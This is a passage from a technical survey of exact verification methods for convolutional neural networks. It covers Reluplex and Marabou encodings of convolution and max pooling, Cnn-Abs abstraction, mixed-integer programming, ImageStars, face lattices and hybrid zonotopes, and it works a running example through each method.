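None of these networks had a convolution layer, but the algorithm needs no change to accept one. Convolution is affine, so in the standard encoding each output value becomes one linear equation. If the pixels of the running example's patch are x₁ and x₂ in the top row and x₃ and x₄ in the bottom row, the equation is

b = x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1.

The pixel x₄ does not appear because its weight is zero. In general, the equation contains only the pixels under the filter, so the solver does not need to store the zeros for the rest of the image.

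Max pooling takes more work. In 2017 Katz and colleagues left it to future work and speculated that the solver could treat it as a further kind of constraint, with repairs and splits like those for ReLU. Carlini and colleagues noted that Reluplex could already handle it if one rewrites the maximum as a ReLU, although they did not test pooling layers. For a 2 by 2 window with the values p, q, r and s, the encoding has three steps:

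u = q + ReLU(p − q)

v = s + ReLU(r − s)

max(p, q, r, s) = v + ReLU(u − v)

Each window therefore adds three ReLU pairs. In the running example one pair is enough because only one pixel varies: max(4 + a, 5) = 5 + ReLU(a − 1). To check that the pooled value stays below 6.5, the solver searches for a value of a with ReLU(a − 1) ≥ 1.5. That would require a ≥ 2.5, which is outside the permitted range.

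The number of variables grows quickly even for a modest network. Suppose a network classifies images from MNIST, a standard set of 28 by 28 pixel handwritten digits. It has four 5 by 5 filters, a ReLU after each convolution output, 2 by 2 max pooling with stride 2, and one fully connected layer that produces the ten scores. The convolution has 24 × 24 × 4 = 2,304 outputs, and the pooling layer has 12 × 12 × 4 = 576 windows.

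| Part of the network | Variables | ReLU pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 784 | 0 |
| Convolution, before and after ReLU | 4,608 | 2,304 |
| Max pooling | 3,456 | 1,728 |
| Scores | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 8,858 | 4,032 |

This count leaves out u, v and the pooled values because they can be substituted into later equations. Reluplex also adds a variable for each of the 4,042 equations, like c in the running example, for a total of 12,900 variables. Even with only one convolution layer, the network has more than 13 times as many ReLU pairs as an aircraft network.

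Taking the maximum before applying ReLU, rather than after, removes the extra pairs. The result is the same because ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers. Each window still needs three pairs for the maximum, but only one for the ReLU instead of four. The total falls from 4,032 to 4 × 576 = 2,304, as many as the convolution would need without pooling.

If the perturbation is small, bound tightening removes more pairs, because a pair that compares p with q is unnecessary once the bounds show that one of them is always larger. The remaining pairs can still take a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues warn that additional ReLUs slow Reluplex down. In their example, the size of a perturbation is the sum of the changes to all pixels. This requires absolute values, which they encode as |x| = ReLU(2x) − x, so an MNIST image needs 784 ReLUs on top of those in the network. Later exact solvers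 have had to handle convolutional networks much larger than this one. They include Marabou, which Duong calls the successor of Reluplex in a paper on the verifier NeuralSAT.

### Leaky-Reluplex and Conv-Reluplex

A group led from Tongji University in Shanghai extended Reluplex twice, first to networks that use the Leaky ReLU activation function. A ReLU neuron whose input is negative for all training images always outputs zero, and training can no longer adjust its weights. Leaky ReLU avoids this "dead neuron" problem by multiplying negative inputs by a small positive number k instead of replacing them with zero. *Reluplex made more practical* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced this version of the solver, Leaky-Reluplex. Its code page specifies the same test cases as the original solver, with k = 0.2.

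The abstract of the 2020 paper gives as its motivation that Reluplex cannot handle other activation functions. That is true of the ReLU rule as Katz and colleagues wrote it, but a change to the equations would also have worked, because for k between 0 and 1

LeakyReLU(x) = kx + (1 − k) · ReLU(x).

Each leaky neuron still needs one ReLU pair, with two cases for the solver to handle. A dedicated rule may be faster or more convenient, but it does not let Reluplex verify any network that it could not already verify in principle.

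The second extension is Conv-Reluplex, which Xu, Li and colleagues (2021) presented in a six-page paper at SEKE, a conference on software and knowledge engineering. According to the abstract, the framework verifies a network's convolution and pooling layers and generates adversarial examples when the network misclassifies. Xu and colleagues tested it on MNIST and report that the adversarial examples improved the original network and that its classification precision could increase significantly.

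The abstract does not specify how the framework handles the two kinds of layer. A tool could use the standard encoding, or it could leave the convolution and pooling layers out of the solver and search only the fully connected layers that follow, over a box of possible feature values. The second option makes the query much smaller. If the box over-approximates the reachable features, a proof remains valid, but a counterexample may not correspond to any image.

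The running example shows how this can happen. Suppose the patch has two features, f = ReLU(1 + a) and the pooled value m = max(4 + a, 5). As a varies, f covers [0, 3] and m covers [5, 6]. A solver given only these ranges could return f = 2.5 and m = 5 as a counterexample. But f = 2.5 requires a = 1.5, which makes m = 5.5. A solver with the full encoding would reject the combination, because both features depend on the same a. Mapping such a counterexample back to an image is also difficult in general, since max pooling discards all but the largest value in each window.

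Better classification after retraining does not show that a network has become more robust. Retraining also changes the weights, so any proof about the original network no longer applies and the new one has to be verified from scratch. Attacks can produce adversarial examples too, usually with much less computation. To show that the solver's examples are better for training, one would have to retrain the same network with an equal number of examples from an attack and compare the results. Judging Conv-Reluplex as a verifier requires knowing how many queries it settled, how long they took, and how large the networks and perturbations were, but the abstract does not report these figures.

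## Making exact solvers cope with larger convolutional networks

The aircraft networks that Reluplex verified have 300 ReLUs each, less than half the number of values that a single 3 by 3 filter produces from an MNIST image. Critics therefore object that exact solvers only work on toy problems. Developers have responded mainly by using approximation inside the solver. Quickly computed bounds determine the state of most ReLUs (active or inactive), and the exact search handles the rest.

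### Marabou

Marabou started as a from-scratch rewrite of Reluplex that supported two types of nonlinear constraint, ReLU and max. Version 2.0, which Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) describe in *Marabou 2.0*, supports more than ten and no longer uses the Reluplex procedure by default. It accepts convolutional networks and residual connections, according to its entry in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024). Marabou encodes convolutions as linear equations, as Reluplex would.

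Marabou no longer has to rewrite max pooling with ReLUs. For m = max(4 + a, 5) in the running example, it introduces two variables, d₁ = m − (4 + a) and d₂ = m − 5, and requires both to be at least zero. Since m equals one of the two values, d₁ or d₂ must be zero. To split, the solver lowers the upper bound of d₁ to zero in one case, which gives m = 4 + a. In the other case, it lowers the upper bound of d₂ to zero, which gives m = 5. A 2 by 2 window therefore has four cases instead of eight. ReLUs get similar extra variables. A split then changes only bounds, so the simplex engine does not have to rebuild its equations. Wu and colleagues found that this cut the engine's running time by more than half.

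Reluplex repairs one ReLU pair at a time, and a repair can break another pair. Its replacement, DeepSoI, adds up the violations of all the constraints and tries to reduce the total. For a pair (b, f) with f ≥ 0 and f ≥ b, a suitable measure of violation would be the smaller of f and f − b, which is zero exactly when f = max(0, b). If the total reaches zero, Marabou has found a counterexample. Otherwise, it splits on the constraint it estimates will affect the total most.

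At every new search state, Marabou also computes a range for each neuron by passing linear bounds through the layers. These ranges over-approximate the true ones, so a verifier that stops once it has them is incomplete. If a complete search follows, loose bounds only slow it down, because the solver has to split on ReLUs that tighter bounds would have shown to be stable. *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, 2026), a tutorial by one of the developers, lists the bounds among the features that give up completeness for scalability, which is right only for a verifier that stops there. Marabou does lose completeness on functions such as the sigmoid, a smooth activation function, since no finite number of splits makes it linear.

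Wu and colleagues compared version 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries from four applications, allowing one processor core and one hour per query. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604 to 57 megabytes.

Marabou can also produce the checkable proofs that Katz and colleagues left to future work. In the running example, where bound tightening refuted b ≥ 3.5, the proof needs only the equation b − a − c = 0, because its left side would be at least 3.5 − 2 − 1 = 0.5. When a proof needs several equations, it lists a multiplier for each one, and the weighted sum of the equations contradicts the bounds in the same way. If the solver had to split, the proof is a tree with one such contradiction at every leaf. *Marabou 2.0* reports proofs for 113 of 180 queries on the aircraft networks, with 1.46 million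 leaves in total. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, although *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reduced proof sizes by an order of magnitude on several benchmarks.

Proofs can also speed up the search. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou with a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false assignments satisfying a formula. The SAT solver keeps track of which ReLUs are active. When Marabou refutes a combination of ReLU states, PICID checks which of those states the proof used, and the SAT solver rules out every other combination that contains them. An independent checker accepted over 99% of PICID's proofs. PICID gave one wrong answer, and its proof showed which steps could have caused the error. The proofs do not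 cover preprocessing, and PICID supports only ReLU, so max pooling would again have to be rewritten in terms of ReLUs.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses such refuted combinations in later Marabou queries. A combination that is impossible for a perturbation of 0.05 is also impossible for 0.03, because the smaller perturbation set lies inside the larger one. This helps when a user runs many queries to find the largest perturbation that a network tolerates. Marabou's release on PyPI, the public Python package repository, is version 2.0.0 and runs on a single thread by default. Adding Gurobi is recommended on its PyPI page for speed.

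### Cnn-Abs: verifying a smaller network first

Ostrovsky and colleagues built Cnn-Abs, a tool that removes most of a convolutional network and passes the rest to an exact verifier (Marabou in their experiments). Cnn-Abs starts at the deepest convolution or max pooling layer that has no fully connected layer before it. It computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron in that layer, then cuts the connections leading into the layer, so each neuron becomes an input that can take any value within its bounds. Cnn-Abs then deletes all hidden neurons that no longer influence the output.

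The smallest network in the experiments, network A, has 2,719 neurons, including 860 ReLUs and 205 max pooling neurons. Its last pooling layer has only 36 neurons. When the network is cut at that layer, those 36 neurons become free inputs, and the only other neurons that still influence the output are 90 fully connected ones, 40 of them ReLUs.

Each neuron's bounds contain every value it can take in the original network, so the smaller network is an over-approximation, meaning that it can produce every output the original can, and possibly others. If Marabou proves that the smaller network has no counterexample, the original has none either. If Marabou finds one, Cnn-Abs runs the original network on the counterexample's pixel values. If the original fails too, the counterexample is genuine. Otherwise it is spurious, and Cnn-Abs restores some of the neurons it cut off and tries again.

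For a small example, suppose the layer has three neurons. The first two come from the patch in the running example, f = ReLU(1 + a) and m = max(4 + a, 5). The third is g = ReLU(d), where d is a pixel elsewhere in the image that varies between −1 and 1. The correct class leads its rival by

y = m − f + g − 2.5,

and the property to prove is that y stays positive. After the cut, f can take any value in [0, 3], m any value in [5, 6] and g any value in [0, 1]. Marabou finds f = 3, m = 5 and g = 0, which gives y = −0.5. The pixels no longer affect the output, so their values in this counterexample are arbitrary, say a = 0 and d = 0. On these pixels the original network computes f = 1, m = 5 and g = 0, so y = 1.5 and the counterexample is spurious.

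If the refinement step restores f and m, both depend on the same a again, and m − f is 5 if a ≤ −1, 4 − a if a lies between −1 and 1, and 3 if a ≥ 1. Since m − f is always at least 3, y ≥ 0.5, which proves the property even though g is still cut off.

Restoring f alone would not have helped. It could still take any value in [0, 3] while m took any value in [5, 6], so the combination f = 3, m = 5 would still be possible. The same is true of any single neuron whose bounds were already exact, because such bounds lose only the relations between neurons, and restoring a relation requires restoring at least two neurons.

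Repeated refinement eventually restores the original network, so Cnn-Abs is sound and complete if its underlying verifier is. Cnn-Abs verifies properties of the pixels. Ostrovsky and colleagues describe Conv-Reluplex as also splitting the network into convolutional and fully connected parts, but verifying properties of the hidden layer where the two parts meet.

### Which neurons to restore

Cnn-Abs scores every cut-off neuron and restores the highest-scoring ones first. Ostrovsky and colleagues compared five scoring rules and a random order on 100 MNIST images, using network A with a perturbation of 0.03 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. For this test they cut the network at the first ReLU layer, which has more neurons to rank.

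| Rule | Neurons restored first | Solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centered | closest to the middle of the layer | 75 | 225 s |
| All Samples | highest average value over the test images | 75 | 222 s |
| Sample Rank | highest value on the image in question | 75 | 271 s |
| Single Class | highest average over test images of the same class | 77 | 289 s |
| Majority Class Vote | high averages for several classes | 75 | 228 s |
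| Random | any | 73 | 184 s |

Majority Class Vote computes the average for each class, then takes the square root of the sum of the squared averages. The times are averages over the queries that each rule solved, so a rule that solves more hard queries can look slower. The choice of rule made little difference, because the random order solved only four fewer queries than the best rule. The position of the cut mattered more. In the main experiment, with the same network and perturbation size, Single Class solved 87 queries when the cut was at the last pooling layer.

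### Tighter bounds for max pooling

The tighter the bounds on the cut-off neurons, the fewer spurious counterexamples there are. Cnn-Abs computes the bounds with linear programs, which require linear inequalities in place of each max function. Let m be the maximum of the values vᵢ, where vᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. The lower bounds are simply m ≥ vᵢ for every i. For the upper bounds, Ostrovsky and colleagues use

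m ≤ λ + Σ max(0, uᵢ − λ) · (vᵢ − lᵢ) / (uᵢ − lᵢ)

with two choices of λ: the largest lower bound, and the smallest upper bound that is at least as large as it. To see why the inequality holds, take the vᵢ that is the maximum. Its term plus λ is the height of a straight line that rises from λ at vᵢ = lᵢ to uᵢ at vᵢ = uᵢ. Since λ is at least lᵢ, this line is never below vᵢ, and the other terms can only add to it. A further inequality uses only the value with the largest upper bound. If one value is certain to be the largest, the tool sets m equal to it instead.

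Suppose p lies in [0, 4] and q in [1, 3]. The inequalities are then m ≤ 0.75p + q and m ≤ 3 + 0.25p. At p = 2 and q = 1, the true maximum is 2 and the new upper bound is 2.5. The earlier bounds that Ostrovsky and colleagues compare with give 3, even when combined in the best way.

### What Cnn-Abs gained

The main experiment used three MNIST networks with one or two filters per convolution layer. Networks A and B (4,564 neurons each) have two convolution layers, and C (4,636 neurons) has three. Their accuracies are 93.7%, 96.2% and 86.6%. Each query tested whether a perturbation could make the second-ranked class for the image score higher than the top-ranked one, so a proof does not rule out a change to one of the other eight classes. The time limit was one hour per query and 800 seconds for each attempt on a reduced network. The table gives the number of queries solved out of 100, first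 by plain Marabou and then by Cnn-Abs.

| Perturbation | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100, 100 | 96, 97 | 76, 79 |
| 0.02 | 87, 94 | 51, 67 | 15, 22 |
| 0.03 | 71, 87 | 9, 22 | 1, 5 |

Marabou solved 506 of the 900 queries and Cnn-Abs solved 573, which is the 13% increase in "realistically solvable queries" that the paper reports. On the queries that both solved, Cnn-Abs took 15.7% less time on average. The benefit was largest on queries of medium difficulty. At a perturbation of 0.03, which is less than 8 grey levels out of 255, Cnn-Abs still left 95 of the 100 queries on network C unsolved.

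Almost all the gain came from proofs. Cnn-Abs proved 526 properties, 147 of them while computing bounds and 349 on the first reduced network, before any refinement. Of the 47 counterexamples it found, 33 required the full original network. Only 22 of the 573 answers came from a partly restored network, so the scoring rules hardly mattered. Ostrovsky and colleagues conclude that slow, gradual refinement is ineffective. A simpler tool that tried one reduced network and then went straight to the original might do nearly as well. The paper does not specify whether plain Marabou had the new pooling bounds, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from removing neurons.

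In *Abstraction and Refinement*, Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022) also verify a smaller over-approximation of the network and refine it when a counterexample proves spurious. On aircraft, MNIST and colour-photograph benchmarks, their method cut Marabou's verification time by 86.3% in the best case.

### The mixed-integer encoding

An exact verifier can also use a general-purpose optimiser instead of a dedicated solver. A mixed-integer linear program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode an unstable ReLU with one variable t that must be 0 or 1. If b is the ReLU's input, f its output, and l and u are bounds with l ≤ b ≤ u, the four inequalities are

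f ≥ 0

f ≥ b

f ≤ u · t

f ≤ b − l · (1 − t)

If t = 0, the first and third inequalities give f = 0, and the second then requires b ≤ 0. If t = 1, the second and fourth give f = b, and the first then requires b ≥ 0. The encoding is therefore exact for any valid l and u, even loose ones. A stable ReLU needs no t because it is linear.

The optimiser first lets t take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. If that program has no solution, the property holds. If the solution has a fractional t, the optimiser may have to try t = 0 and t = 1 separately. How often it has to do so depends on how closely the relaxed inequalities follow the ReLU, and this depends on l and u. Eliminating t gives

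f ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l).

In the running example, b = 1 + a lies in [−1, 3], so at b = 0 the relaxation allows f to be as large as 0.75, although the true value is 0. The loose bounds [−2, 4] allow 1.33. Some earlier encodings used symmetric bounds, −M and M, which allow 2 when M = 4. Any excess over the true value can produce a false counterexample that the optimiser must eliminate by splitting.

For max pooling, the verifier first discards every value in the window whose upper bound is no larger than another value's lower bound. In the example patch, this removes the pixels 0 and 2. Each remaining value gets its own 0/1 variable, and these variables must add up to 1.

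Tight bounds take time to compute, so Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic and use linear programs only for neurons that might still be unstable. They removed their optimisations one at a time on a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs and a perturbation of 0.1. The full verifier took 3.5 seconds per image on average. Using linear programs from the start raised this to 7.8 seconds. Computing the bounds for all possible images instead of for the perturbation set raised it to 58 seconds, after a one-off hour of preparation. Using symmetric bounds raised it to 4,598 seconds, nearly all spent computing bounds.

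Four of their MNIST networks, tested at the same perturbation size, confirm that the total number of ReLUs is a poor guide to difficulty.

| Network | ReLUs | Unstable, average | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Same layers, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Larger convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
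| Fully connected, trained for provable robustness | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The fully connected network was slow to verify partly because the bounds could not rule out any of the nine rival classes. On the larger convolutional network, the bounds ruled out about seven on average.

For the network in the first row, the verifier found either a proof or a counterexample for every test image. Tjeng and colleagues report that it was 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex at finding the smallest change that leads to a chosen wrong class, but they took the Reluplex times from another paper.

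Marabou has a mode that computes bounds and then passes the whole problem to Gurobi as a mixed-integer program. Wu and colleagues included it because Gurobi and Marabou's own search tend to do well on different queries. A verifier can also keep 0/1 variables for only some of the unstable ReLUs and let the variables for the rest take fractional values. Liao and colleagues took this approach, called partial mixed-integer programming, in 2025. It leaves fewer cases to search, but the relaxed ReLUs make the result an over-approximation.

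## Computing the exact set of outputs

Exact set propagation computes every output the network can produce from the perturbation set and can trace any of those outputs back to the inputs that cause it, whereas a constraint solver stops at the first counterexample it finds. The claim in the running example is that f = ReLU(1 + a) stays below 2.5. Reluplex returned a single counterexample, a = 1.5. An exact set method returns the whole reachable set, [0, 3], and all the violations, the values of a from 1.5 to 2.

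A complete list of violations also shows how common they are. In their 2025 paper *StarV*, Tran, Choi and colleagues attached a probability distribution to the perturbation set and added up the probability of every region that leads to a violation. For one of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, their tool divided the reachable set into 376,352 pieces, of which 80,621 violated the property. The violations had a total probability of about 9 in a million, and the calculation took 21 minutes. The verifier nnenum, which stops at its first counterexample, took 1.6 seconds. A random sample of ten million inputs gave an estimate of 0.4 in a million. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, so the two calculations may have measured slightly different things.

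Another reason to compute exact sets is to measure how much an approximate method overestimates, according to Tran and colleagues, who introduced ImageStars in 2020.

The exact set is difficult to compute because it can have a huge number of pieces. The network is affine as long as no ReLU changes state and the same pixel remains the largest in each pooling window. The perturbation set therefore divides into regions, and the network maps each region to one polytope. ImageStars, face lattices and hybrid zonotopes are three ways to store the result.

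### ImageStars

An ImageStar consists of an anchor image c, generator images v₁ to vₘ, and linear constraints on the weights α₁ to αₘ. It represents all images of the form

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, where Cα ≤ d.

Each row of the matrix C, with the matching entry of d, defines one constraint. In the running example, the patch has an anchor with rows (0, 4) and (2, 5) and one generator with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). The generator's weight a must satisfy a ≤ 2 and −a ≤ 2.

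To see how an ImageStar passes through a convolution layer, write K(x) for the convolution of x without its bias, and β for the bias. Since K is linear,

K(x) + β = (K(c) + β) + α₁K(v₁) + … + αₘK(vₘ).

The result is another ImageStar. The verifier convolves the anchor and each generator, adds the bias only to the anchor, and leaves the constraints unchanged. In the example, the anchor becomes 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 and the generator becomes 1, so the output is 1 + a. If the verifier also added the bias to the generator, the bias would count 1 + a times instead of once. The generator would then be 0, and the output would be 1 for every a.

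NNV, the tool in which Tran and colleagues implemented the method, computes the convolution with the routines of an ordinary deep learning library, so the verifier never has to write it as a matrix. The other affine layers work the same way. Average pooling turns the example patch into 2.75 + 0.25a. Batch normalisation scales all the images but shifts only the anchor. A fully connected layer first flattens each image into a column of numbers.

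### Splitting at ReLU and max pooling

At a ReLU layer, the verifier goes through the values one by one. If a value is never negative, nothing changes. If it is never positive, the verifier sets that entry to zero in the anchor and in every generator. If it can have either sign, the verifier makes two copies of the ImageStar and adds a constraint to each. In the running example, the split is at a = −1:

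- for −1 ≤ a ≤ 2, f = 1 + a
- for −2 ≤ a ≤ −1, f = 0

The verifier then has to check the next value in both copies.

At a max pooling layer, the verifier lists the candidates in each window, which are the entries that could be the largest. If a window has only one candidate, the verifier copies that entry from the anchor and the generators. If it has several, the verifier makes one copy of the ImageStar for each candidate and adds constraints that make that candidate at least as large as the others. The example patch splits at a = 1, where its two candidates, 4 + a and 5, are equal.

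Neither kind of split introduces new weights, so every piece of the output still depends on the same a as the input. To find the violations of "f stays below 2.5", the verifier adds the constraint 1 + a ≥ 2.5 to the copy with −1 ≤ a ≤ 2, which leaves 1.5 ≤ a ≤ 2. Substituting these values of a into the original ImageStar gives all the images that violate the property. Tran and colleagues used this method to produce an altered photograph of a bell pepper that VGG19 classifies as a strawberry.

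### How many pieces there can be

If a ReLU layer has N inputs, each of them can double the number of sets, so a single ImageStar can turn into 2ᴺ. For max pooling with p₁ by p₂ windows and an output of h by w values in c channels, the worst case is

(p₁ · p₂)^(h · w · c).

The 3 by 3 convolution with 32 filters described earlier has 21,632 outputs, so the ReLU layer after it could produce 2²¹⁶³² sets. A 2 by 2 pooling layer directly after the convolution would have 5,408 windows and could produce 4⁵⁴⁰⁸ sets, or about 10³²⁵⁶.

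A layer can reach these numbers only if the image varies in enough independent directions. With one generator, the perturbation set is a line segment. Each unstable ReLU in the first layer cuts the segment at one point, so N ReLUs produce at most N + 1 pieces. With two generators, each ReLU cuts a flat region along a straight line, and N lines produce at most 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 pieces. For the layer with 21,632 ReLUs, the limits are 21,633 pieces with one generator and about 234 million with two. Later layers can divide each of these pieces further.

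The running example has one generator and two cuts, so the pair of features f and m = max(4 + a, 5) has three pieces, not four.

| Range of a | f | m |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to −1 | 0 | 5 |
| −1 to 1 | 1 + a | 5 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 + a | 4 + a |

The fourth combination, f = 0 and m = 4 + a, would require both a ≤ −1 and a ≥ 1, so its ImageStar is empty.

The pieces are independent, so a verifier can process them in parallel. At best, this divides the running time by the number of processors, which does little to offset exponential growth. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), which uses NNV, still describes the exact method as often infeasible for high-dimensional inputs or very large networks.

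Later work on ImageStars has mostly reduced the memory each set needs. A generator for a single pixel consists almost entirely of zeros, and StarV stores only the non-zero entries. In a test with 20 varying pixels on VGG16, a 16-layer classifier for photographs, StarV's sets took up to 39 megabytes, compared with up to 590 for ordinary ImageStars. Tran and colleagues used the new format to prove robustness for VGG16 when 3,000 pixels varied by a tiny amount. The proof took about two hours, while the ordinary format ran out of memory. However, the final set had 4,871 weights, and since exact splitting never adds weights, the increase suggests that this run used approximate sets.

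The same algebra can describe uncertain weights instead of uncertain pixels, because for a fixed image a convolution is also linear in its filter weights. In *ModelStar*, Zubair, Johnson and colleagues (2026) apply linear set propagation to uncertain weights, including those in convolution layers. They report verifying robustness for up to 60% more images than existing methods.

### Face lattices

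A method that uses ImageStars has to solve linear programs to find out whether a value can change sign. Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks*, avoid this by storing the coordinates of the vertices of each piece, which is a polytope. They also store its face lattice, a record of which faces contain which others. A polytope's faces range from its vertices and edges up to the polytope itself. A tetrahedron, for example, has 15 faces: 4 vertices, 6 edges, 4 triangles and the tetrahedron itself.

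For an affine layer, the verifier replaces each vertex v with Wv + b and keeps the face lattice, since an affine map preserves which vertices belong to which face. If the layer maps the set into fewer dimensions, the verifier still keeps the full lattice for later splits.

To check whether a ReLU is unstable, the verifier looks up the neuron's value at every vertex. A linear function on a polytope always takes its largest and smallest values at vertices, so no linear program is necessary. If some vertices are positive and others negative, the hyperplane on which the neuron's input is zero cuts through the set. (A hyperplane is a flat boundary with one dimension less than the space around it.)

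Suppose such a hyperplane separates one vertex of a tetrahedron from the other three. The split then has four steps:

1. Find the faces that the hyperplane cuts. The verifier starts with the edges that have a vertex on each side, here three. Any larger face that contains a cut face is also cut, which adds three triangles and the tetrahedron itself.
2. Build the cross-section. Each cut face produces a new face of one dimension less, so there are three new vertices, three new edges and one new triangle. They contain each other in the same pattern as the faces they came from.
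3. Divide the old lattice. Faces with a vertex on the positive side go into one part and faces with a vertex on the negative side into the other. The cut faces go into both.
4. Add the cross-section to both parts.

The results are a smaller tetrahedron with 15 faces and a truncated one with 21. In the running example, the convolution's output is a line segment with vertices −1 and 3, and the hyperplane is the point 0. The cut lies a quarter of the way along the segment, which corresponds to a = −1. ReLU then sets the neuron's value to zero at every vertex of the negative part.

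For max pooling, the hyperplanes are the places where two values in a window are equal. The verifier compares two values at a time, splits the set if either can be larger, and drops the smaller value in each part. A 2 by 2 window takes three comparisons to find its largest value, so Yang and colleagues give a worst case of 2³ⁿ sets for n windows. The ImageStar method's worst case is 4ⁿ, or 2²ⁿ, because it splits the set only by which of the four values in each window is largest.

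To trace errors back to inputs, the verifier stores a second list of vertices for each piece, giving the vertices of the matching region of the perturbation set. The network is affine on that region, so the vertices correspond one to one, and every split adds matching vertices to both lists. In the running example, the piece from f = 0 to f = 3 corresponds to the region from a = −1 to a = 2. Cutting the piece at f = 2.5 cuts the region at a = 1.5, and every input from there to a = 2 violates the property. For an image classifier, this shows which pixels cause the error and over what range of values.

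The weakness of this representation is the number of vertices. A box in which n values vary independently has 2ⁿ vertices and 3ⁿ faces. A single colour pixel has three values, so its box has 8 vertices and 27 faces. The box for ten colour pixels has more than a billion vertices and about 200 trillion faces, so the lattice is too large to store even before the first split.

Yang and colleagues tested their exact method with one varying pixel on a network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At the smallest perturbation, their method took about a fifth as long as NNV's exact method.

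They also used reachable sets to compare training methods. For every photograph of a plane that a network classified correctly, they let the most sensitive pixel vary and measured how far this could move the two highest scores, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The average movement was 0.040 for a network with ordinary training, 0.012 for one trained on adversarial examples, and 0.010 for one trained with TRADES, which balances accuracy against robustness. Distillation, which trains a network on another network's output probabilities, only reduced the movement to 0.034. This agrees with earlier work that found that distillation gives a false sense of robustness. A verifier that only returned "robust" or "not robust" could not have measured these differences.

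### Following only the most sensitive neurons

Because the exact method can produce millions of sets, Yang and colleagues also offer a faster version. In each layer, it ranks the neurons by their effect on the output, estimated from the output's gradient, and splits fully only on a chosen fraction of them. When a ReLU outside that fraction would split a set, the verifier keeps only the part with more vertices, assuming that more vertices carry more geometric information. In a pooling window, it discards the part in which an unselected value is the largest. If neither of the two values it compares was selected, it again keeps the part with more vertices.

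The result is an under-approximation, so any error it contains is real, but a discarded part may contain errors too. In the running example, both parts have two vertices, so the rule does not determine which to keep. If the verifier kept the part with a ≤ −1, it would return only f = 0 and miss every violation. Yang and colleagues call the method sound, meaning that it includes no impossible outputs. It would not be sound as a verifier, because it could report this false property as proved.

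They measured the saving on one CIFAR-10 image, with a perturbation of 0.10 in one pixel.

| Share of neurons selected | Time | Sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2 s | 143 |
| 20% | 24.2 s | 11,445 |
| 60% | 268 s | 223,970 |
| 100% (exact) | 2,930 s | 2,722,864 |

Plots of two of the ten scores show that even a few sets can roughly outline the exact region. This suggests that a few sets could help find errors, but they could miss a small error region that lies in the gaps.

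Yang and colleagues turned the fast version into an attack. It computes the reachable sets for one pixel with 1% of the neurons selected, chooses the altered image closest to a misclassification, and moves on to the next pixel until the network misclassifies the image or time runs out. They attacked 400 images on a CIFAR-10 network and 200 on VGG16. Changing a few pixels was enough to cause errors in the CIFAR-10 network, while VGG16 needed more changes. Each pixel took about 2 seconds on the smaller CIFAR-10 network and 25 seconds on VGG16.

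### Hybrid zonotopes

A hybrid zonotope holds all the pieces in one set. An ordinary zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed directions, each scaled by its own number between −1 and 1. A constrained zonotope adds linear equations that these numbers must satisfy. A hybrid zonotope also has binary variables, which can only be −1 or 1:

x = c + Gξ + Hζ, where Aξ + Bζ = d.

Here ξ contains the continuous variables and ζ the binary ones. Each choice of ζ gives one constrained zonotope, so a set with m binary variables is a union of up to 2ᵐ constrained zonotopes, as *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) explains.

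The ReLU in the running example shows how the encoding works. The equations are easier to read if the variables keep their natural ranges and the binary variable t is 0 or 1. Rescaling them all to the standard form is routine. Let f and r lie in [0, 3], let g and s lie in [0, 1], and require

f + r = 3t

g + s = 1 − t

f − g = 1 + a

If t = 1, the second equation makes g zero, so f = 1 + a, which is possible only for a ≥ −1. If t = 0, the first equation makes f zero, and the third requires a ≤ −1. This one set therefore contains the same two pieces as before.

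Besides a, the encoding of each ReLU has four continuous variables, one binary variable and three equations. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves that this many per ReLU are enough for any fully connected ReLU network. A layer with 21,632 ReLUs therefore needs at most 86,528 continuous variables, 21,632 binary variables and 64,896 equations, while the ImageStar method could need 2²¹⁶³² sets.

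The set is compact because it leaves the cases unsolved. It contains much the same information as the mixed-integer encoding of Tjeng and colleagues, and checking whether any output in it violates a property means solving a mixed-integer program. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* reports that this difficulty currently limits hybrid zonotopes to small networks. A verifier can make the program easier to solve by letting some binary variables take any value between −1 and 1, but the set is then an over-approximation, as *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022) notes.

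### Hybrid zonotopes for convolutional networks

In *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, Zhang and Xu (2025) extended the method to convolution by turning the whole network into a fully connected one. They write each convolution and average pooling layer as a sparse matrix. Both this step and the ReLU encoding are exact.

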